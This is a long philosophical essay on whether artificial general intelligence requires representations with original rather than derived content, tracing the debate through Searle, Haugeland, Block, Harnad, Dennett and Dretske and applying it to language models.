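# Whether artificial general intelligence requires computation over representations with original content

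## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that carries over from one kind of task to another, including tasks that are new to the machine. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the term caught on in the mid-2000s among researchers who wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, programs that do one thing well in one setting. Researchers usually judge how close a machine is to AGI by setting it problems and scoring its answers.

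Some philosophers hold that no score could settle the matter. Intelligence, on their view, depends on inner states that mean something, and the meaning has to be the system's own. A road sign means "bend ahead" because drivers and highway authorities treat it that way. A driver's thought that there is a bend ahead does not seem to need anyone else to treat it as anything. If every inner state of a computer is like the sign, and only the people who build and use the machine give those states a meaning, then the computer is not intelligent however well it performs. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

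1. General intelligence involves flexible, goal-directed behaviour.
2. Such behaviour depends on computation over representations, that is, on rule-governed changes in inner states that stand for things.
3. The content of those representations must be original: it must not depend on anyone else's interpretation, convention or intention.
4. Current machines have only derived content, which their designers and users supply.
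5. So current machines are not intelligent.

Different authors supply different parts of this argument. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, a philosophy thesis at the University of York, comes close to the positive half by tying general intelligence to mental computation that grounds itself in "underived meaning from the world". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the negative half, arguing that language models have only derived content. However, Keshet concludes that they cannot bear moral responsibility, not that they lack intelligence.

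The argument claims only that original content is necessary for general intelligence, and a system could have such content and still be very stupid. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) holds that cognition requires a system to handle symbols at least partly because of what they mean, but explicitly does not offer a full list of conditions for cognition or intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's older physical symbol system hypothesis, quoted in *Interaction and resistance* (2016), made the stronger claim that symbol processing is both necessary for general intelligence (anything that has it will turn out to be a symbol system) and sufficient for it (any large enough symbol system can be organised to have it).

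### Which steps stand without the others

Much of the disagreement is about which step of the argument to reject. Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills that reach goals under previously unknown conditions, and holds that a system does this by reasoning over indirect and incomplete representations of the world. Someone could accept that intelligence requires both flexibility and representation, but hold that it makes no difference whether the representations' content is original or derived, so long as they correspond to the world well enough to guide action.

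*Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Luxembourg, rejects an earlier step, the one from intelligence to representation, arguing that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers already have workable definitions of intelligence that never mention mental representation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes even the opening step, since he denies, as *Unsocial Intelligence* notes, that a machine needs "general" intelligence to match or surpass human performance. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived content for both brains and machines, and counts current language models as meeting its own test for intentionality. Grzankowski accepts the requirement that meaning play some role but doubts the step about machines, because a system that learns might acquire meanings that no engineer gave it.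 Unlike the other steps, that one is about the machines of a particular date, so a new design could make it false without affecting the rest of the argument's steps.

The originality requirement can be read in two ways. It may mean that flexible, goal-directed behaviour cannot occur without original content. This is a prediction, so if a machine behaves flexibly, either it has original content or the prediction is wrong. Or the requirement may mean that a machine could behave as flexibly as anyone likes and still not count as intelligent, because the states that produced its behaviour lack original content. No behavioural test can refute this second reading, but its defenders need to explain what original content contributes if the behaviour can occur without it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that leading models have matched or beaten people on tests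 of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and these results make the first reading more vulnerable than the second.

### Representation, content and computation

A representation is an inner state or external sign that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Street maps, thermometer readings and the thought that there is a dog in the yard are all representations. *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2013) distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that represents something, and it has its own causes and effects. The content is what the representation is about or what it represents as true.

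The map's vehicle is ink on paper, and its content is that these streets meet in this arrangement. The thermometer's vehicle is the pattern of lit segments on its display, and its content is that the air is at 22°C. The thought's vehicle is presumably some pattern of brain activity, and its content is that there is a dog in the yard. Vehicle and content can vary independently. A drawing and a spoken description can have the same content, and one mark can have different contents in different codes.

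A representation's content is also more than the object it picks out. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) gives two examples. The name "Zeus" has a content although it names nothing. The biological terms "renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart) apply to exactly the same animals, but calling a sheep a renate means something different from calling it a cordate.

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Despite its name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. An intention to finish an article has intentionality, but so do a belief, a fear, a sentence and a fuel gauge. Speaks defines original intentionality as aboutness that other cases of aboutness do not explain. The fuel gauge is about the petrol because people designed it to inform them, so its aboutness derives from theirs. On the usual view, theirs does not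 derive from anyone else's. Authors also use "intrinsic", "underived" or "non-derived" for much the same idea.

Philosophers disagree about whether computation requires representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes the computational theory of mind as the view that cognitive states and processes consist in the occurrence, transformation and storage of representations, which makes representation part of the theory by definition. Dewhurst defends a mechanistic account on which a device can compute without representing anything. He is responding to the philosopher Mark Sprevak, who points out that the standard examples of computation, such as a clerk turning some ink marks into others by rule, seem to involve representation throughout. If Dewhurst is right, "computation over representations" is a stronger requirement than "computation", because a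 machine could do any amount of computation without using representations.

### An entry in a register

Grzankowski gives an example from the low-level workings of an ordinary computer. A register, a small storage slot in the processor, holds eight binary digits. The first four are an operation code and the last four specify a memory location. Engineers describe a certain entry as meaning "load address 3 into register 6". When the processor reaches this entry, the voltages for the first four digits trigger a particular procedure, the remaining digits determine where that procedure fetches from, and a stored value moves. The entry's meaning is not a further cause in this sequence.

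Suppose the entry is 01100011. The same pattern is 99 as a plain binary number and a lower-case c in the standard code for text. Grzankowski favours reading it as an instruction because engineers built the processor so that such a pattern starts a particular procedure. The digits themselves don't favour that reading over the other two. Calling the entry an instruction is correct and helps explain what the machine does, but the content comes from outside.

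At least part of the entry's role is a fact about the machine, because once the chip exists, the entry makes it load from address 3 whether or not any engineer remembers why. But the engineers do seem to be needed to make the entry *for* loading, so that a chip that did something else with it would have gone wrong, since a broken chip follows the laws of physics exactly as a working one does. Representation requires this difference between going right and going wrong.

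### Two senses of "derived"

People who call a machine's content derived may mean that humans produced it or that it has no meaning without human interpretation. These two senses are easy to confuse.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) uses the example of an encyclopedia to show how many readers come to conclude that no artifact could ever have original content. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. A computer that stores the same text and answers typed questions is still a tool, and its answers mean something because of how people use them. Even if the computer has a goal of its own, such as winning at chess, one still wants to say that people gave it the goal. The entry calls this a persuasive theme but adds that "it is not really an argument". The examples give no reason to think that whatever people make must also get its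 meaning from them.

Two cases show how the senses differ. 1000-Word Philosophy (2014) describes a hypothetical slab whose accidental markings match the layout of a town. The markings represent nothing until someone copies them and gives the copy to a traveller as a map. Nobody designed the pattern, but its content is entirely borrowed. A guide dog is the reverse. It recognises a kerb as a place to stop only because people bred and trained it. But its perception of the kerb does not need a person to interpret it, and would be just as much about the kerb if every trainer disappeared.

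So content that depends on interpretation is borrowed in an obvious way, because it disappears or changes if the interpreters disappear or change their minds. Dennett and Haugeland's best-known example of this is a drinks machine built in the United States that goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal, the same state counts as accepting a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The state's content changes because the machine's owners want something different from it, even though the mechanism stays the same.

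If people made a system, it does not obviously follow that its states need an interpreter to have content. A pupil learns geometry from a teacher, but the pupil's thoughts about triangles are still the pupil's own. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses the phrase "anthropogenic debt" for everything computers get from the people who design them and write their data, and holds that models cannot be autonomous until they provide the structure and representations that people now specify. That may well be right about autonomy, but it does not show that a model's states would lose their content without an interpreter.

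Sometimes, however, the maker also produces the meaning. The engineers of the register caused its states to exist and assigned each pattern its job. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd began in 1968 and that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands, worked in the same way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how its hand-written code tied words such as "red" and "block" to features of its virtual world. In both cases, people produced the states, and the states borrowed their meaning from those people. It is much harder to say whether states also borrow their meaning when people set up a learning process and leave it to settle the inner states.

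Dennett rejects the contrast between original and derived content. In his part of the entry he wrote with Haugeland, he maintains that a remembered shopping list has the same status as a written one, so the content of human thought is derived too. If so, requiring original content would rule out general intelligence in people as well as machines. Most defenders of the requirement would take that as a reason to reject Dennett's premise.

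### Intelligence, cognition, understanding, consciousness

General intelligence is the capacity to reach goals flexibly across many kinds of task. Cognition is the set of processes, such as perceiving, remembering and reasoning, that people commonly take to produce intelligent behaviour. Grzankowski connects the two by arguing that "cognitive intelligence", the sort used in language and problem-solving rather than athletics, requires cognition. Understanding is harder to define, but it is roughly a grasp of what something means or why it is so. John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment about a person who follows rules for Chinese symbols without knowing Chinese, concerns understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish understanding from content. They argue that some language models can have inner states with meaning of their own, but do not claim that those models understand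 anything or have minds.

Consciousness, meaning having experiences, enters the debate mostly through definitions. Keshet requires an intrinsically intentional state to have meaning *for the subject*, and denies that a thermometer has such states partly because it does not experience temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that a state be meaningful independently of outside interpreters. Under Keshet's definition, showing that a machine has original content requires first showing that it has a point of view, which is very nearly the same as showing that it is conscious. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's definition, whether a machine has original content and whether it is conscious are separate questions, at least to begin with. Authors who seem to disagree about machines are sometimes only using different definitions, and Millière and Buckner make the same complaint about "reasoning"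 and "understanding".

### How a language model gets its inner states

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units arranged in layers, in which every connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In the first, the network receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and computes the probability of every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a system that continues text plausibly but is poor at following instructions. In the second stage, engineers train it further on example conversations, and then on answers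 that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The weights set by this training stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone trains the model again. The activations are the values that the units take on while the network processes a particular input, and they change with every token.

If a language model has representations, patterns of activation are the natural candidates for their vehicles. Engineers wrote the procedure for training the model, but they did not assign meanings to the patterns that training produced, as the designers of the register did. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that these vectors are not arbitrary or conventional in the way that the symbols of older programs were, since tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. This does not establish that the vectors have original content, because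 the regularities that shape them are regularities in what people have written, and a pattern can track the contexts in which a word appears without being about the thing the word names. Saying that the model only predicts tokens does not settle the question either. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does, and it leaves out the second stage of training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction.

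## 1980 to 1990: the charge that programs only borrow their meaning

The best-known argument that computers only borrow their meaning comes from Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle attacked a view he named "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of programs to test ideas about the mind.

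His test case was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

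### The room

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the English rules the program.

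He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native Chinese speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English. From outside, his answers in the two languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

In the Chinese case Searle does everything that the computer does and still doesn't understand Chinese, so running the program isn't enough for understanding it. He argues that a program has only a syntax (rules about the shapes and order of symbols) and no semantics (meanings for the symbols). He writes that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them.

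This conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, because Searle denies only that a program could be enough by itself. He thinks that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain, perhaps with a quite different chemistry. The claim that current machines have only derived content therefore needs a further premise, that nothing else about those machines, such as their history or their connections to the world, gives their states a meaning. The Chinese room argument also assumes perfect performance, so it can't support the prediction that machines without original content will behave less flexibly. It supports only the other reading of the originality requirement, on which a machine could behave perfectly and still lack intelligence.

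Searle thinks people naturally talk as if machines had minds because tools are extensions of our purposes, and we extend our own intentionality to them. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open and that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. In his reply to the commentaries published with the article, he called actual mental states cases of *intrinsic* intentionality, and everything else *observer-relative*. For example, "Carter believes he can win the election" describes a mental state of Jimmy Carter's, while "*Es regnet* means it's raining" describes what German speakers mean when they use the sentence, which has no mental state of its own.

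The examples in the second category differ. The German sentence has meaning, although that meaning comes from convention. The door may not have even borrowed content, if talk of its knowledge is just a figure of speech. Searle insists on separating the intrinsic from the observer-relative because a science of the mind has to distinguish minds from other things. If that distinction depended only on the observer, anyone could decide that hurricanes have minds and that people don't.

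### Whether the whole system understands

One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room does not. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is only a part of him.

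That inference is not valid, since a whole can have a property that one of its parts lacks. Defenders of the systems reply gave the example of a computer, whose bare hardware may be unable to sort a list although a program running on it can. They also pointed out that the man would say no if asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but if asked in Chinese, he would follow the rules and hand back symbols that mean "of course". This did not persuade Searle, because he thinks the second answer is just more symbols to which nobody in the room has attached a meaning.

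Searle also compares the two supposed subsystems, saying that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes the Chinese subsystem purely in terms of shapes, and the dispute is about whether a system that fits such a description can *also* know about hamburgers. Describing a brain as cells that fire when other cells fire would also leave out any knowledge of hamburgers.

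Searle's argument is stronger when he asks what reason anyone has to believe that the Chinese subsystem understands. As far as he can see, the only reason is that it has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between. But at some level of description, he argues, his stomach also processes information and runs any number of programs. If that is enough for understanding, then stomachs understand. Neither Searle nor his opponents have shown whether the system understands anything. To settle the question, they would need to explain what gives an inner state its content and why a stomach's states have none.

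Searle's own account is that brains have the right causal powers to produce intentionality, which he considers a biological product like milk or sugar. He argues that nobody expects a simulation of photosynthesis to make sugar. He also considers a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the nerve connections with water pipes and has the man turn the valves according to the program. The right answers come out of the pipes, but Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

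However, some simulations produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, so it matters whether thinking is more like making sugar or more like adding. Searle doesn't say which causal powers matter, so his account gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his wider target was functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it a mental state, whatever it is made of. A functionalist will say that nothing is missing if the pipes reproduce all the causal roles.

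### How rules can respect a meaning they do not supply

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland explained how a program's outputs can make sense even if the program does not respond to meaning. He described a computer as an automatic formal system, meaning a formal system that makes its own moves. A formal system, such as chess, has tokens, a starting position, and rules that determine which moves are legal. The rules depend only on the types and positions of the tokens, so it makes no difference whether the pieces are wood or ivory.

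Some formal systems also have an interpretation, which assigns meanings to the tokens so that the legal moves make sense. A calculator that adds 27 and 15 follows rules about digits. A 7 above a 5 gives a 2 with a 1 to carry, and 2, 1 and the carried 1 give a 4, so the result is 42. The rules don't refer to quantities, but they always give the correct sum when the digits stand for numbers in the usual way. Haugeland's motto for such devices was "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

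Somebody has to choose the rules so that this works, and the rules don't determine the interpretation. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes *and*. If low stands for "true", the same gate computes *or*, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Both readings fit everything the gate does. As with the register entry, the engineer's intention determines which reading applies.

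This led Haugeland to ask where original meaning comes from. A printed sentence borrows its meaning from the beliefs of the people who use it. If those beliefs are also symbols that the brain manipulates by rule, and symbols always need an interpreter, then the brain needs an interpreter, which needs another, and so on. Borrowing has to stop somewhere, so anyone who thinks the mind is a kind of computer has to explain how at least some symbols in people, let alone machines, come to mean something without an interpreter. Unlike the symbols on a printed page, those in a running computer act on one another in ways that are consistent with their interpretation, but the gate does this too, and it fits two interpretations equally well.

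### A machine that looks everything up

The Chinese Room makes it hard to tell whether the man lacks meaning or only the right sort of mental process, because he seems to lack both. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that isolates the question of process. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block wanted to show that even a complete capacity for sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence.

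Block's programmers take every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence. It does nothing but search and copy in this way until the hour is up.

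The list would be enormous. Suppose there are only 10,000 (10⁴) possible sentences at each turn. Two turns allow 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ conversations, and 20 turns allow (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block uses larger figures. He supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree in which the programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's turns multiply the possibilities. The judge has ten turns in the 20-turn example, which gives (10⁴)¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ conversations, still far too many to store.

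Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. The machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

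Block says in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it borrows from its programmers. It does borrow from them. If it prints a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun, and Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius because he copies each one's moves against the other. But if the same machine came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, its processing would be just as elementary and it would be just as unintelligent. Block holds that a machine people equip with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even when it is largely the parents' work.

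So the case supports the idea that intelligence needs more than the right behaviour, but not the idea that it needs original content. The accidental machine borrows no meaning from anyone, and it is still unintelligent. It lacks what Block calls "richness" of processing, which he suspects has to do with applying abstract principles, though he admits that he can't say exactly what it is. The example doesn't rule out a machine with rich processing whose states all have derived content, and it doesn't show that such a machine would be unintelligent. Unlike Searle, Block thinks that some systems in which people shuffle symbols by rule would be intelligent, and that others fail because the causal relations among their states don't mirror the relations among ours.

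The size of the table also limits the conclusion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the whole task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion of possibilities. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential search. Block replies that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded that inner process matters, and he is right. But we can learn very little from a machine too big for the universe about what a machine that fits inside it would need to converse that well. The smaller machine might need representations, or even original content, and the table is no evidence either way.

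### Connecting symbols to the world

Another reply to Searle, which he heard at Yale, is that Schank's program had no contact with hamburgers. According to this reply, if the computer were inside a robot that had a camera and working arms and could walk about and hammer nails, its symbols would be about something. Searle answers that this gives up strong AI as he defined it, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, with more Chinese symbols to match than before. Some come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

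His first point is correct, but it leaves open whether a machine could have original content that doesn't come from its program alone. The second relies again on what the man inside doesn't know, so it has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. A symbol could carry content about the hamburger in front of the camera whether or not the man is aware of it, and a nerve cell behind the eye doesn't know what it signals either. Searle does show that a camera isn't enough to explain the symbol's content. Something must also make the symbol mean *hamburger* rather than, say, a round brown patch of light or the electrical signal in the camera's cable.

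In his reply to critics, Searle conceded that he could come to attach content to a formal symbol. If one of the rules told him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign, he would soon work out that the sign probably meant "pass the salt". So ties between symbols, things and actions can give symbols a meaning, at least for somebody who already has a mind. It remains an open question whether they can do this for a system that doesn't already have one.

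The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that the right kind of ties could. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared a purely symbolic program to a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, in the way that codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts. But if Chinese were to be the person's *first* language, every definition would lead only to more symbols, and the search would never reach anything that the symbols are about. (The octopus thought experiment of 2020 raises much the same worry about language models.)

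Harnad's solution was to build symbols up from the senses. The system begins with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sense organs. These let it tell one thing from another. From them it extracts categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything else. Some of these might be innate, but the system would learn most of them by sorting things and correcting its mistakes. Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning them. The names of the categories are the elementary symbols, and all other symbols get their meaning from combinations of these. If a system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

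Harnad's proposal answers Searle better than the simple robot reply does. The man inside the robot receives symbols that the camera equipment has already prepared, so he never performs the step that Harnad thinks gives them meaning. That step, turning light into a pattern that resembles its source, is a physical process that nobody can carry out just by following rules about the shapes of symbols.

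The theory has more trouble with error. Suppose the horse detector responds to a donkey in poor light. We want to call this a mistake, but we could also say that the detector is correctly picking out horses-or-donkeys-in-poor-light. Harnad answers that feedback from the consequences of sorting things wrongly sets the standard. Whose standard this is depends on the source of the feedback. If a trainer marks each answer right or wrong, the trainer's idea of a horse seems to set the standard, and the content looks derived again. If the system itself suffers when it confuses horses with donkeys, the standard might be its own. A system could have the same cameras and detectors in both cases, so sensory connection doesn't distinguish them.

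### Dennett's case that all content is derived

Searle's argument, Haugeland's question and Harnad's proposed solution all presuppose that human thoughts have a kind of meaning that a program's symbols might lack. Daniel Dennett rejected this assumption. He thought that we attribute beliefs and desires to things because doing so helps us predict them. In principle, one could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing electrical energy through its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or by reasoning from how its designers meant it to function, which he called the design stance. But good chess computers are too complicated for either method, even for their builders. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out its best move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and he held that having beliefs is nothing more than being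 a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict in this way.

On Dennett's view, there is no sharp line between a person's real beliefs and the beliefs we attribute to a machine. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes the underlying idea as intentionality "rooted in a stance that we are free to adopt or not", and remarks that critics have attacked it, often intemperately. Dennett denied that we can give a thing a mind, or take its mind away, by choosing how to talk about it, though his view does sound that way. His reason was that an observer can't choose which predictions come true.

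Dennett's fullest argument that human content is derived, *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), begins with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and then, after a move to Panama, quarter-balboas. Even before the move, the machine sometimes makes mistakes by accepting a metal slug or rejecting a good quarter. The laws of physics explain these mistakes just as well as the successes. As far as its mechanism goes, the machine could just as well be a perfect detector of quarters-or-slugs. Dennett says only the shared intention of its designers, builders, owners and users makes it a quarter detector, and so makes some of its responses errors.

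The machine's job also doesn't change at any precise moment. Dennett and Haugeland ask whether, on its first day in Panama after ten years of accepting quarters, the machine correctly detects its first quarter-balboa or mistakes it for a quarter out of something like habit. They also ask whether it would make any difference if the machine had a counter that had already passed 1.4 million coins and now added one more. It is hard to care about the answers, because nobody thinks that the machine's state *really* means one thing or the other.

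Dennett then tells a story in which people do start to care. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to sleep in a capsule until then. You can't trust anyone to look after the capsule for that long, so you build a robot to carry it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers you can't foresee, and compete or cooperate with robots carrying other sleepers. So you have to give it senses, the ability to plan, and enough independence to revise its goals as conditions change. Philosophers such as Searle would say that the robot's states have only derived content, however clever it becomes, because you built it to serve your interests.

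But Dennett points out that this story is a version of one the biologist Richard Dawkins told in 1976 about all living things. Genes can't perceive or plan, but over many generations natural selection has surrounded them with bodies and brains, including ours, that keep them going. If the robot's content is derived because the robot exists to preserve its owner, then our content is derived too, because we exist to preserve our genes. Dennett concludes that "our own intentionality is exactly like that of the robot".

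### Produced by selection, or interpreted by someone

The parallel looks weaker once we separate content that something else produced from content that needs an interpreter. Natural selection produced human brains. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea of people as survival machines, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But one can accept the biology and still reject his conclusion. What the coin machine's state means depends on what its owners want. Natural selection is a process in which some variants leave more descendants than others, and it has no wants and interprets nothing. So human thoughts can't borrow their meaning from selection in the way that the machine's state borrows its meaning from its owners.

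The robot is a harder case than the coin machine, which apparently needs a current interpreter. While the robot's owner sleeps, nobody interprets its states, but it still makes a mistake if it takes the edge of a cliff for level ground. The owner gave the robot its goal, and if the owner's old intentions still determine what counts as a mistake, its content is derived. But if the robot's own need to keep running now determines this, or if its goals have drifted so far that it no longer protects the capsule, it is not obvious that the owner still contributes anything to the meaning of its states. Dennett could be right that people and the robot are alike but wrong to conclude that neither has original content. Perhaps both have it, even though something else produced each of them.

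Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks the argument at an earlier point. He takes "derived" to mean, at a minimum, that something external partly explains a system's intentionality. Dennett's parallel therefore holds only if natural selection explains why we have the minds we have, as a programmer's design explains a program. Some philosophers of biology, among them Elliott Sober, deny that selection explains the traits of individuals at all. For example, an animal is born with a useful mutation that its brother lacks. The brother dies young, and the mutant has a daughter with the same trait. She has it because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and her uncle's death had no effect on that.

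Other philosophers, including Karen Neander, reply that selection does help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay also allows that selection might explain why a trait is common in a population even if it doesn't explain why one animal has it, and this may be all that Dennett needs. So the objection shows only that Dennett relied on a disputed claim about evolution. The other difficulty remains. Nanay points out that even if selection does explain human minds, this doesn't guarantee that their content is derived.

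Another of Dennett's arguments concerns interpretation. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible gas that sometimes explodes in their marshes. All the gas they have met so far is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another hydrocarbon gas, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any hydrocarbon gas. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles which it means. Dennett thinks that no deeper fact settles it either, and he says the same about evolved functions in general. When two interpretations of what something is for are equally well supported, he argues, there is no fact about which is correct, and so no fact about what it means.

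If he is right, human content depends on interpretation whether or not natural selection made us. But the example shows only that meaning can be vague at the edges. It may be unsettled whether "glug" covers acetylene, but the word plainly doesn't mean *cow*. And if every content needed an actual interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need one too, which is the regress that led Haugeland to ask about original meaning. Dennett can avoid this by saying that a system only has to be *interpretable*, meaning that its behaviour shows patterns that would support good predictions, whether or not anyone makes them. However, a state would then have its content because of facts about the system and its surroundings, without needing an interpreter, and that is very close to what his opponents mean by original content.

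## 1981 to 1993: theories of natural content and Dretske's argument about intelligence

If a state gets its content from facts about the system and its surroundings, philosophers still have to specify which facts. Several tried in the 1980s, and the American philosopher Fred Dretske set himself especially strict rules. He wanted a recipe for a thought that used only ingredients we already understand. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of university course notes, quotes him comparing this to a recipe for candy, which can't teach anyone what candy is if it lists candy as an ingredient. A recipe for thought likewise can't include interpretive attitudes, "not even the attitudes and stances of others", which excludes the wishes of designers and users as well as Dennett's intentional stance. According to the notes, Dretske accepted Searle's main point, that manipulating symbols by rule isn't enough,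 and asked what one would have to add.

### What a compass can't get wrong

Dretske started from a relation he called *indication*. Roughly, one state of affairs indicates another if the two reliably occur together. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give the example of a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and if the tree stood in a dry place, it also indicates that the year was wet. The ring indicates these things whether or not anyone ever sees it.

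Dretske thought that even an ordinary compass has some original intentionality for this reason. Its needle indicates which way the Arctic lies. It doesn't indicate where the polar bears are, even if they all live in the Arctic, because it wouldn't follow them if they moved south. So the needle can be "about" one thing without being about another that happens to be in the same place, as thoughts can.

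However, a tree ring can't be mistaken, and representation requires the possibility of mistakes. The problem comes from the definition of information, which Rupert (2018) sets out in *Representation and mental representation*. A state v carries the information that i is the case only if P(i | v) = 1, which means that i is certain given v and the laws of nature. Suppose that a farmhand has an inner "cow" state that horses sometimes activate. The probability of a cow, given that state, is then less than 1, so the state carries only the information that a cow *or a horse* is present. Everything that activates the state becomes part of what it indicates, so nothing that activates it counts as an error.

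This is the *disjunction problem*, named after the "or". Dennett's drinks machine and Harnad's horse detector both had it. To solve it, a theory of content has to shorten the list without relying on anyone's view of what the state is supposed to mean.

### How reward turns an indicator into a representation

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that an indicator becomes a representation when a system recruits it to control behavior. If a state S indicates a feature F of the surroundings, and the system comes to use S to trigger some action *because* S indicates F, then S acquires the function of indicating F. Dretske held that S then represents F. S fails at this function if it switches on when F is absent, just as a heart fails at its function if it doesn't pump.

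Dretske's standard case was learning by reward. Lockery and Stich describe a rat in a cage with a lever and a light, where pressing the lever produces food only while the light is on. Before training, several states in the rat's brain indicate that the light is on, but none of them makes the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, one of those states comes to control the pressing. It would not have gained control if the food hadn't depended on the light.

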